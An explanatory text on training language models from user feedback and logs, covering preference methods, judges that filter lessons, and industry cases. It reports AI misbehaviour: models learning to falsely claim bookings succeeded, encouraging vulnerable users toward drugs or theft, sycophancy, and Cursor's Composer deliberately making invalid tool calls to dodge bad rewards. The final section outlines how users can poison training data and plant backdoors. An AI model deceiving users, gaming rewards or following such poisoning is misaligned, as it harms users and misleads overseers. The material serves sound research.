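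At the start, the model and its copy assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the formula with 38 and halves that of the formula with 40. The expression in square brackets becomes ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.386. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making both answers less probable, as long as the worse answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Some developers add the ordinary imitation loss on the better answer to prevent this.

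A thumbs-down doesn't supply a pair, because it marks one answer as bad without providing another. A method called KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Liu and colleagues used it to train two models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on answers that had received positive or negative feedback. They tested both on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. With LMSYS data, Vicuna's MT-Bench score stayed at 6.09 and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3. With WildChat data, its scores were 6.15 and 24.3. Mistral, which started out much weaker, improved from 3.09 to 5.08 on MT-Bench and from −19.0 to 11.7 on WildBench with WildChat data, but gained little from LMSYS data. The labels therefore helped the weaker model but mostly had no effect on the stronger one or made it worse.

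### Rewriting the flawed answer

When users complain about a response, they usually say more than that it was bad. Jin and colleagues use this extra information in a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which has two versions.

In the first, a model finds messages where a user tried again with feedback. The model in training uses the feedback to rewrite its earlier answer, and the rewrite and the original become a pair for DPO. A reward model, which scores answers for quality, removes pairs where the rewrite scores lower than the original. Each example also includes a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences that a model wrote from past conversations. Because the persona is part of the input, the model learns to follow such descriptions, and training doesn't have to build one person's tastes into the weights.

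The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, on WildChat conversations from 1,268 users. They first replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama to avoid training on another company's output. The users' complaints were about ChatGPT's replies, so some may not fit the Llama replies they now follow.

OpenAI's o3 compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations. The trained model won 52.0 per cent of the comparisons, up from 32.5 per cent before training. A control model, trained the same way except that Llama wrote its new answers from scratch without seeing the users' feedback, won 46.3 per cent. The feedback therefore accounts for about 6 of the 20 points gained. It added only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval, where the untrained model scored 20.9, the control 34.7 and the full method 35.2.

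RLHI's second version needs no follow-up, so it can use conversations that ended after one answer. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the user's persona scores them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. This raised the AlpacaEval score to 77.9, but a control with a reward model given no information about the user reached 77.0. The persona made more difference to how well the answers suited the user, where the model won 61.0 per cent of comparisons and the control 52.7.

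Ten human judges compared 50 answers each and also preferred both trained versions to the original Llama, in 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of cases. Adding a persona at the time of use slightly lowered the scores for following instructions, by 1 to 2 points.

Jin and colleagues also tried the first version on mathematics, using 10,000 wrong solutions and simulated users who pointed out the faulty step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. Feedback can therefore help even when it doesn't contain the answer, though these simulated users always pointed to a real mistake.

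The most useful result for a provider is that most of the rewriting method's gain came from filtering out bad pairs. In the comparisons on users' conversations, the method gained more than 20 points with filtering but only 2.5 without it.

### Hindsight self-distillation

Kleine Buening and colleagues use neither rewriting nor a reward model. They rely on the observation that a model can often identify what was wrong with its answer once the user's reply is in the prompt. They run the model over the same answer twice, once with the original conversation and once with the user's follow-up added to the prompt, then train the model to bring its probabilities without the follow-up closer to those with it. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to match another's probabilities, but here the same model is both teacher and student.

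Let o be the follow-up and hᵢ the conversation up to the answer together with the answer's first i − 1 tokens. The loss for one answer is

loss = Σᵢ KL( π(·|hᵢ) ‖ π̄(·|hᵢ, o) )

where π is the model in training, and π̄ is the same model with the follow-up in its prompt, which the program holds fixed during each step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q. It is the sum of p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v)) over every token v that could come next, and it equals zero when the two sets are the same.

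Take two tokens from the clerk's first formula, "MAX" and "40", and suppose that the model considers only two options at each point. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Token in the answer | Alternative | Probability before her correction | Probability after it | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | IF | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.002 |
| 40 | 38 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.76 |

For the second row, the calculation is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.90) = 1.76. Nearly all of the loss comes from "40", so training makes that token less probable and barely changes the rest of the formula. DPO, by contrast, scores an answer as a whole.

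In practice the researchers use a signal that takes less compute: the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first, calculated only for the tokens in the answer. Here it is ln(0.63/0.60) = 0.05 for "MAX" and ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20 for "40". Training makes a token more probable if its value is positive and less probable if it is negative. If the answers come from the model being trained, this has the same effect on average as the full loss. When a user changes the subject, the two sets of probabilities are almost identical and the model learns little. The researchers showed this with examples such as a user who asks for an email and then for 27 × 4.

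They trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. The hard prompts in the results below come from Arena-Hard-v2 and are mainly about mathematics and coding.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
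| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The gains are small except for Qwen3-4B's on AlpacaEval, and Qwen3-4B also got worse at hard prompts. But most scores rose or stayed level, even though imitating the same logs had done so much damage. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval (to 50.7) and IFEval (to 84.5), but fell to 13.4 on hard prompts. The logged answers came from older OpenAI models, which makes the signal less accurate. A provider would use its own model's recent answers and might do somewhat better.

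The clerk's case shows a weakness in the method. It makes "40" less probable, but it also makes "38" more probable in reply to a question that never mentioned 38 hours. The method is unlikely to teach the model to ask, because a model that already has the correction doesn't need to.

It also has no defence against a dishonest follow-up, because the signal doesn't separate benign users from hostile ones, as Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge. When all the data came from one simulated user who liked short, casual answers, their updated Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85 per cent of comparisons after only 50 interactions. Learning that fast is alarming in weights that millions of people share, though it is welcome in an adapter for a single customer.

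### Turning complaints into rules

A more cautious approach is to work out what the complaint means before training on it. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, do this with a system called UNO:

1. The model reads each conversation and turns the feedback into rules for a better answer. It discards conversations that yield none.
2. It revises its original answer with the help of the rules, which produces a pair for DPO.
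3. Software groups conversations with similar questions and similar rules.
4. For each group, the system measures a "cognitive gap". The model sees only the users' questions and guesses what rules a good answer should follow. A second, smaller model scores how far those guesses lie from the rules in the logs, from 0 to 1.
5. If the average gap is at most 0.45, the system trains an adapter on the group's pairs. It keeps the adapter only if a judge, which has the rules from the logs, prefers its answers to the original model's often enough.
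6. If the gap is larger, or the adapter fails the test, the system trains a critic instead. The critic predicts what a user would object to in a draft, and the unchanged model then revises the draft.

The gap is based on the idea that a model can recognise a good suggested rule if it's close to what the model has already learned. A rule far from anything the model would have generated may be valuable new knowledge or noise, and the model can't distinguish between them. In the clerk's case, the model might well generate "allow for the contracted hours", but it is unlikely to generate "use 38 hours".

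Wang and colleagues tested UNO on MemoryBench, in which simulated users comment on a model's answers. They used Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and is the largest model trained in this section's experiments. UNO raised the average score on all four kinds of task for both models, by 0.8 to 3.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.8 to 6.1 for phi-4, but half of these eight gains were not statistically significant. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without UNO's groups and checks, did much worse. It lowered the score in five of the eight cases, and phi-4's score on long inputs with short answers fell from 46.5 to 32.6.

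According to an appendix, the gap test saves computing time but doesn't directly affect the final scores, because the judge's later check also catches the bad groups. The gap test cut DPO training by between 53 and 78 per cent on three kinds of task and not at all on the fourth, though these figures come from only 12 groups of conversations. The judge's check mattered much more. When the researchers skipped it and kept each adapter from the end of training, Qwen3-8B scored 69.2 on short inputs with long answers, compared with 77.1 with the check and 74.4 before any training.

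UNO has further limits for a provider. It leaves the core weights unchanged, because it keeps a separate adapter for each group and picks one for every new question. The extra criticism step made answers take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average. UNO also doesn't discard a suspicious conversation just because it has a large gap. A model would never predict the fraudster's bank number, so UNO would probably send that rule to a critic, which could then recommend the number to other users.

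### Extracting knowledge from many conversations

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also has the model write down what it has learned, but then trains those notes into its weights. The model reads records of its past attempts one at a time and adds one or two general lessons after each. It repeats this process ten times with random variation, producing ten sets of notes.

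The second step, which comes from *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), resembles hindsight self-distillation:

loss = average over i of KL( π(·|hᵢ) ‖ π₀(·|e, hᵢ) )

In this notation, e is one set of notes, and π₀, the teacher, is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round. The model in training writes an answer without the notes, and the program moves its probabilities towards those of the teacher, which is given the notes. Here the teacher's input includes what many earlier attempts had in common, but not this user's next message. If the notes said that employers differ, this training could therefore teach the model to ask for the clerk's hours.

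So far the evidence comes from two simple games, with no human users. In Frozen Lake the model crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes, and in Sokoban it pushes a box to a target. The researchers removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to work them out from messages about what had happened. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 7.5 per cent of Sokoban puzzles at first. Training with raw records raised this only to 7.8 per cent, while training with notes raised it to 21.4 per cent, above the 18.2 per cent the model achieved with the notes in its context.

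Notes also worked better when the model had written them about its own attempts. In Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B went from 7.3 to 31.1 per cent with its own notes, but only to 22.7 per cent with notes from the larger Qwen3-4B. A provider should therefore probably generate notes with the model it plans to update. In the Frozen Lake experiments, the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, stayed close to its starting value.

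Results from games make this method look better than it would in conversations, because every player faces the same rules, whereas a rule that suits one person in a conversation may be wrong for the next. When Wang and colleagues merely looked up rules from similar conversations and put them into Qwen3-8B's context, the model scored lower than it did without any rules. General notes do help with privacy, since a note like "full-time hours differ between employers" doesn't reveal anyone's pay or sick leave. But the training program still shows the model the earlier conversation, so the provider has to clean that too.

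### When the user's words make training worse

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps in writing training examples. They took conversations in which users had given negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers, either from the user's request alone or from the request, the original answer and the complaint together. They then trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations each time.

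| Source of conversations | Model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions of MT-Bench, but it hurt in every case on the harder requests of WildBench, where Vicuna ended below the 26.0 it had scored before any training. Choosing conversations with complaints did not help on WildBench either. Models trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests did at least as well in all four comparisons, though most differences were tiny.

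One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already clear and complete. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may stop doing what the request says. The example of the 38 hours showed the same problem, and another of their measurements also suggests it. On LMSYS, a reward model given only the original request scored the answer written with the user's complaint above the one written without it in just 19 per cent of cases. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figure was 48 per cent. The extra material in those answers made sense only to someone who had read the complaint.

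Most of the complaints followed answers that had missed what the person wanted, and refusals made up less than 3 per cent of the answers in every group that the researchers checked. A provider can therefore use complaints to find where its model fails, even when they make poor training material.

These results are hard to reconcile fully with those of Jin and colleagues, who found that rewrites based on feedback beat rewrites from scratch. Unlike Liu's team, Jin's filtered its pairs, trained on comparisons instead of imitation, and tested mainly on users' ongoing conversations. Without filtering, Jin's team found a gain of 2.5 points, which suggests that the filter explains much of the difference. Much of the overall improvement in Liu's experiment probably came from copying a stronger model, which a provider wouldn't have if it were updating its best one.

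For each of its 600,000 candidates, the invented provider can check whether the user's first message contained what the model needed to avoid the mistake. If someone asked for two sentences and got four paragraphs, the first message was enough, and the model can safely learn from a rewrite or from hindsight. If the user supplied a new fact later, as the clerk did, the provider should have the model write an answer that asks for the fact or allows for it, and pair that with the original answer. If neither is possible, it can drop the conversation. The provider can be strict, because even a tenth of its candidates would be four times as many conversations as Kleine Buening's team used.

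## Judging which conversations teach the right lesson

Honest users can still give a model the wrong lesson. Someone may thank the assistant for a formula she hasn't tested, or accept a wrong date because she doesn't know the right one. The judge therefore can't rely on the user's reaction and has to decide whether the answer in a candidate lesson did what the user needed.

The judge can be wrong in two ways. A false accept keeps a failed conversation as a lesson, and a false reject discards a successful one. The judge can also abstain when the evidence is unclear, in which case the conversation provides no lesson. Abstaining more often reduces false accepts but also leaves fewer lessons.

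Suppose that 360,000 of the invented provider's 600,000 candidates are successes and 240,000 are failures. The table compares two judges it might use. (These figures are made up too.)

| | Strict judge | Lax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 60% (216,000) | 80% (288,000) |
| Failures accepted | 3% (7,200) | 16% (38,400) |
| Lessons in total | 223,200 | 326,400 |
| Share of lessons that are failures | 3.2% | 11.8% |

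The strict judge gives up 72,000 good lessons to keep out 31,200 bad ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage a bad lesson does.

### Nightly training in a simulated shop

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, compared judges by training two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, on their own work every night. The 127 simulated runs, which Kongsilp calls "lives", lasted from 14 days to a year.

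Most runs used the smaller model in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 1,000 products. Each day the model worked through 30 shopping requests, and a simulated user reacted to each result. Each night a program trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts that the judge had accepted and on recent lessons. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on 50 requests that it never trained on, and scored the purchases from 0 to 100. Before training, the model scored about 13.

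The first experiment compared four judges with no training at all, over 14 days and with five runs for each (one run crashed).

| Judge | Evidence it uses | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user's intended reaction, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
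| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus what the user said | 23.1 |
| No training | None | 14.2 |

When the model judged its own work, its score rose at first, reaching 55 by day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, but it then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp ran five more year-long runs to see whether it would recover. When the model judged itself with the user's words, it peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. When the true outcome was used to judge the work, scores stayed near 62 in every shop experiment, including the only such run that lasted a year.

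Adapters designed to protect earlier learning did not stop the decline. Bad lessons are a more likely cause than forgetting, since 17 to 47 per cent of the lessons in the self-judged runs were failures.

In the shop, though, the model mostly learned to press the "Buy Now" button. Before training, it bought something in only 19 per cent of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After 14 days of training with the true outcome as judge, it bought something in 99 per cent, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A model that collapsed had stopped pressing the button. A few good examples can teach such a simple habit and a few bad ones can undo it, but this may not be true of skills such as writing clear prose or diagnosing a software fault.

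### Polite thanks for a failure

Kongsilp then used a separate small model, the "feedback sense", for the judging. Its input includes the user's request, words and next action, but not what the assistant did. It stays frozen so that the assistant's nightly training can't change its judgments. Scores of 100 and 80 count as a yes, 20 and 0 count as a no, and "null" is an abstention.

An early version of the sense worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly. Four of its five runs ended at 34 to 59 after 14 days, with no more than seven lessons each. Kongsilp then made the users more realistic, so they sometimes complained mildly, gave up politely or moved on without a word. A new version had a confidence threshold that kept false accepts to at most 3 per cent on a held-out sample of reactions, but three of its five runs still fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

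One lesson from those first nights came from a user who wanted loafers for less than $60. The assistant had bought nothing, and the user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The sense gave this reaction the top score with 92 per cent confidence.

The strictest version of the judge first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and gives no judgement if it isn't. On recorded reactions, it counted 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8 per cent for the previous version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59 per cent instead of 70. Four of the five runs with this version were at 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true-outcome judge. The fifth dropped to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

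The four successful runs then declined, to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60. Only 2 to 10 per cent of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the true-outcome judge. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause, though the earlier runs kept their gains for 14 days with even fewer. As Kongsilp points out, limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would settle the question.

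Across 97 of the 14-day runs, final scores tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the lessons (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures, which then raise that share. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since every run starts from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used some version of the sense, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned from anything.

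Those runs had at most six lessons on the first night, so one failure could make up most of the training. Among the invented provider's 223,200 lessons, a single failure would hardly matter, but thousands of polite give-ups that the judge mistook for success might matter.

The experiments have other limits. All the users were simulated, and most conditions had only three to five runs. Kongsilp designed the shop's users and built the strictest sense after seeing its predecessor fail with them. The labelling guide used to build it contained an example almost identical to the loafers reply. The comparison with the true-outcome judge also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the judge, because the other judges triggered a second attempt at failed tasks, and the nightly training used the successful retries.

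A larger model might still mistake polite dissatisfaction for approval. Kongsilp used a model with 32 billion parameters to label the training data for the later versions of the sense. It labeled about half of the politely unhappy reactions as approval, and about half of the sarcastic ones, even though it had generated them itself.

### Random mistakes and mistakes with a pattern

Research on reinforcement learning helps to explain which false accepts are dangerous. In this kind of training, a model tries several answers to each question, a checker scores them, and the training program makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checkers that make mistakes. When the mistakes are random, a measure called Youden's index predicts how quickly the model learns:

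J = share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted

A checker with J = 1 is perfect, and one with J = 0 is no better than a coin toss. The invented provider's strict judge has a J of 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57, and the lax judge has a J of 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64. The lax judge would therefore be slightly better for reinforcement learning if both judges' mistakes were random.

Some models can tolerate many random mistakes in their training scores, but this tolerance varies. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the scores reversed on 40 per cent of the questions. It reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent when trained with correct scores. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent.

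The evidence is mixed on whether random false accepts or random false rejects do more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that false accepts did more harm at the same J in an experiment on code. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found no general reason to prefer either kind of mistake. When the checker accepted half of the wrong programs and rejected 5 per cent of the right ones, the model's best score was 0.878 out of 1. With the two rates swapped, it was 0.896, a small difference between single runs.

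Mistakes that follow a pattern are far more dangerous than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers and planted errors in the checker. When the checker wrongly rejected a common way of formatting answers, the model stopped using that format and then caught up. When the checker accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and stopped improving too early. When the checker accepted every answer containing "python", the model learned to write something that looked like Python code and then give an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. Egashira and colleagues found that a model could collapse completely even if the checker wrongly accepted very few answers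 at the start, because training made such answers more common.

A monthly cycle trains on a fixed set of logs, so the model can't search for such triggers within one training run. But each update changes what appears in the next month's logs. If the judge too readily accepts conversations that end with a friendly farewell, April's update may lead to more of these endings, and May's update would then train on them. The provider should therefore care less about the judge's overall error rate than about what the wrongly accepted conversations have in common.

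Adding more judges may help less than expected. In one result from Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

### When the user cannot see the result

Even a system that read users' reactions perfectly would fail if the users were mistaken. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The assistant has to change bookings or orders in a database that the customer can't see. In one conversation, a customer asked the assistant to cancel all their upcoming flights. The assistant didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it warmly, and the strictest sense accepted the conversation with 99 per cent confidence.

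The sense was right about this customer, as it was about most others, but 80 per cent of the lessons it accepted were failures. After 30 days, the 1.7B model's success rate had fallen from 23 to 4 per cent.

The same model fell to 13 per cent even with the true outcome as judge, possibly because about three quarters of its lessons concerned the airline. Replay might correct that imbalance. With only three runs for each judge, the gap between 4 and 13 per cent isn't statistically significant. The difference was clearest on the airline tasks, where the model ended at 35 per cent with the true outcome as judge and 2 per cent with the sense.

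A provider can reduce this problem by considering what the user could check. The dental clerk can try her overtime formula on a row whose answer she already knows, so her "perfect, thanks" is some evidence that the formula works if she did try it. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. In such cases, the judge should use other evidence, such as a reliable reference work, or abstain.

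### Users who prefer the worse answer

Users may also approve of something that is bad for them even when they see exactly what they are getting. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, the method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

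In one experiment, the model tried to book a trip and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when it mentioned the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips, which was harder for the filter to recognise.

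In another experiment, users were tempted by things like drugs or theft, and only 2 per cent of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise and encourage these users while still giving everyone else sensible advice. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in these conversations, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training data.

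Williams and colleagues invented these vulnerable users, and a language model produced their ratings. The experiments therefore show what training on approval can do to a model, but not how often this would happen with real people. The researchers found similar problems in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small by current standards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

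Five months later, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the hidden instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

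OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account of 2 May says the update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and newer data, that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change had contributed.

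The tests before the release failed for a similar reason. OpenAI's automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged, so it was poorly suited to showing whether the model had become too eager to please. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' positive reactions over the testers' impressions.

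After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to its testers' impressions and block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback.

The episode confirms part of Williams and colleagues' warning, since ratings from real users probably helped make a widely used model worse. But OpenAI described a general change in behaviour and did not report that the model singled out vulnerable people.

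*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, May 2025) measures the effect of training on user approval more clearly. The researchers trained Llama models partly on "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so they trained a second model to predict which ones would. They gave this prediction a small weight in one version and a larger weight in another, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared both with a model trained without it.

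| | Small weight on hearts | Larger weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts from real users | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" (0.72% without hearts) | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user wasn't ending the conversation. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

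The predictor was good at forecasting real hearts. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta later saw across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The model still became less helpful, because a chatbot can be likeable without being useful.

### Judging by what people do afterwards

Actions can be better evidence than ratings, especially when people act on an answer after checking it. Programmers do this all the time, since they keep code that works and delete code that doesn't. The company Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has built a training loop around this. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described it in March 2026. Composer is Cursor's coding model, and each cycle has four steps:

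1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model.
2. Software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant decline.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Because the cycle is short, the feedback almost always concerns the version in training. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The model also responded 10.3 per cent faster. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error, but they come from people using the model for their work.

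Composer also learned two ways to get better rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first threw out examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

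Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. The invented provider wants its model to ask the dental clerk how many hours she works, but a model that learns to ask when it needs information may also learn to ask when it could simply do the work.

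Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulator, because people who need working code complain. That is plausible for code that breaks, but Cursor discovered the problem with the clarifying questions through its own monitoring.

The broken tool calls also show a danger of abstention. Throwing out an example is abstaining, and if a judge always abstains on a certain kind of conversation, the model gets no correction on that kind. A provider can watch for this by tracking each subject's abstention rate from month to month.

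GitHub had a similar experience with Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally aimed for the highest acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. An early version of its newer training rewarded long suggestions too much, and the model padded them with comments until GitHub added a penalty.

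A model's acceptance rate can also rise because it makes fewer suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain reports that a new version of Cursor's code-completion model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If that increase is relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than the acceptance rate alone implies.

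In long tasks, it is also hard to tell which steps helped or hurt the result. When a session includes hundreds of tool calls, one mistake barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a hint at the point of the mistake and trained the model to behave there without the hint as it would with it. This closely resembles hindsight self-distillation, with the hint in place of the user's reply.

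### Setting the judge

The invented provider chooses the strict judge because the extra 31,200 failures that the lax judge would accept are unlikely to be random. Many probably come from the same few causes, such as users politely giving up and answers they couldn't check. The strict judge also leaves more than 200,000 lessons, so the provider is far from the scarcity that may have hurt Kongsilp's runs.

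But the strict judge is less reliable on some subjects than others. Suppose the model is bad at payroll questions, and only 1,000 of 10,000 candidates on that subject are successes. The judge, as strict as before, accepts 600 of the successes and 3 per cent of the 9,000 failures, which is 270. Failures then make up 31 per cent of the payroll lessons. The lessons the judge accepts are therefore least reliable on the subjects where the model is weak, which are the ones the provider would most like to improve.

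The judge may also make more mistakes on unfamiliar subjects. Kongsilp retrained an earlier version of the sense nine times, leaving out one type of task each time. It misclassified between 0.5 and 8.1 per cent of negative reactions as approval on the type left out. The provider should therefore set a separate threshold for each subject, and exclude subjects where too few of the accepted lessons turn out to be right.

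To find out, people have to check a sample. If reviewers examine 1,000 lessons at random and find that 32 are failures, the provider can be fairly confident that the true share lies between 2.1 and 4.3 per cent. At two minutes each, this takes about 33 hours. Reviewers should run any formulas or code and look up factual answers, since otherwise they might accept wrong answers as readily as the users did. They should also note why the judge accepted each failure. If 20 of the 32 came from users who had thanked the assistant for trying, the provider can change the judge to abstain on such thanks, then rerun it on all of the month's candidates.

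## How a user can poison the training data

An attacker can write a conversation to get past the judge that screens training data. For example, a fraudster who passes off his phone number as a bank's only has to make the conversation look worth training on. He doesn't need access to the provider's computers.

### What an ordinary account controls

A user chooses his prompts, his ratings and his follow-up messages. He can also open more accounts and leave training switched on in all of them. He can't change the training program, see the weights or find out which logs the provider selects for training.

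He also can't write the model's replies, so he has to get the model to produce a sentence before he can reinforce it with a thumbs-up. This is easy for a phone number, which he can put in the prompt, and harder for anything the model refuses to write.

How much this limit protects the model depends on the training method. If the provider trains only on ratings, an attacker can only choose among answers the model has already given. If the model rewrites its answer in response to a complaint, the attacker can use the complaint to supply the content of the new answer. In hindsight self-distillation, the attacker's follow-up determines which tokens become more probable. The methods that let the model learn the most from honest users' corrections therefore also give an attacker the most control.

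Some systems learn from a user's messages without a rating or a correction. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied chat models that update a small adapter after each message by learning to predict the user's text. They sent four models a series of increasingly harmful requests, then compared the replies to a final request with and without the updates. The updates raised the share of successful attacks by 13 percentage points on average. Unlike the core weights, the adapter affects only the attacker's session, and the system discards it afterwards.

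A fraudster may want to plant a false fact, while another attacker may want to teach the model an unsafe habit, such as writing code that skips a security check. An attacker may also want to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a word or phrase. Tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the backdoor. Vandals may want to make the model worse in general.

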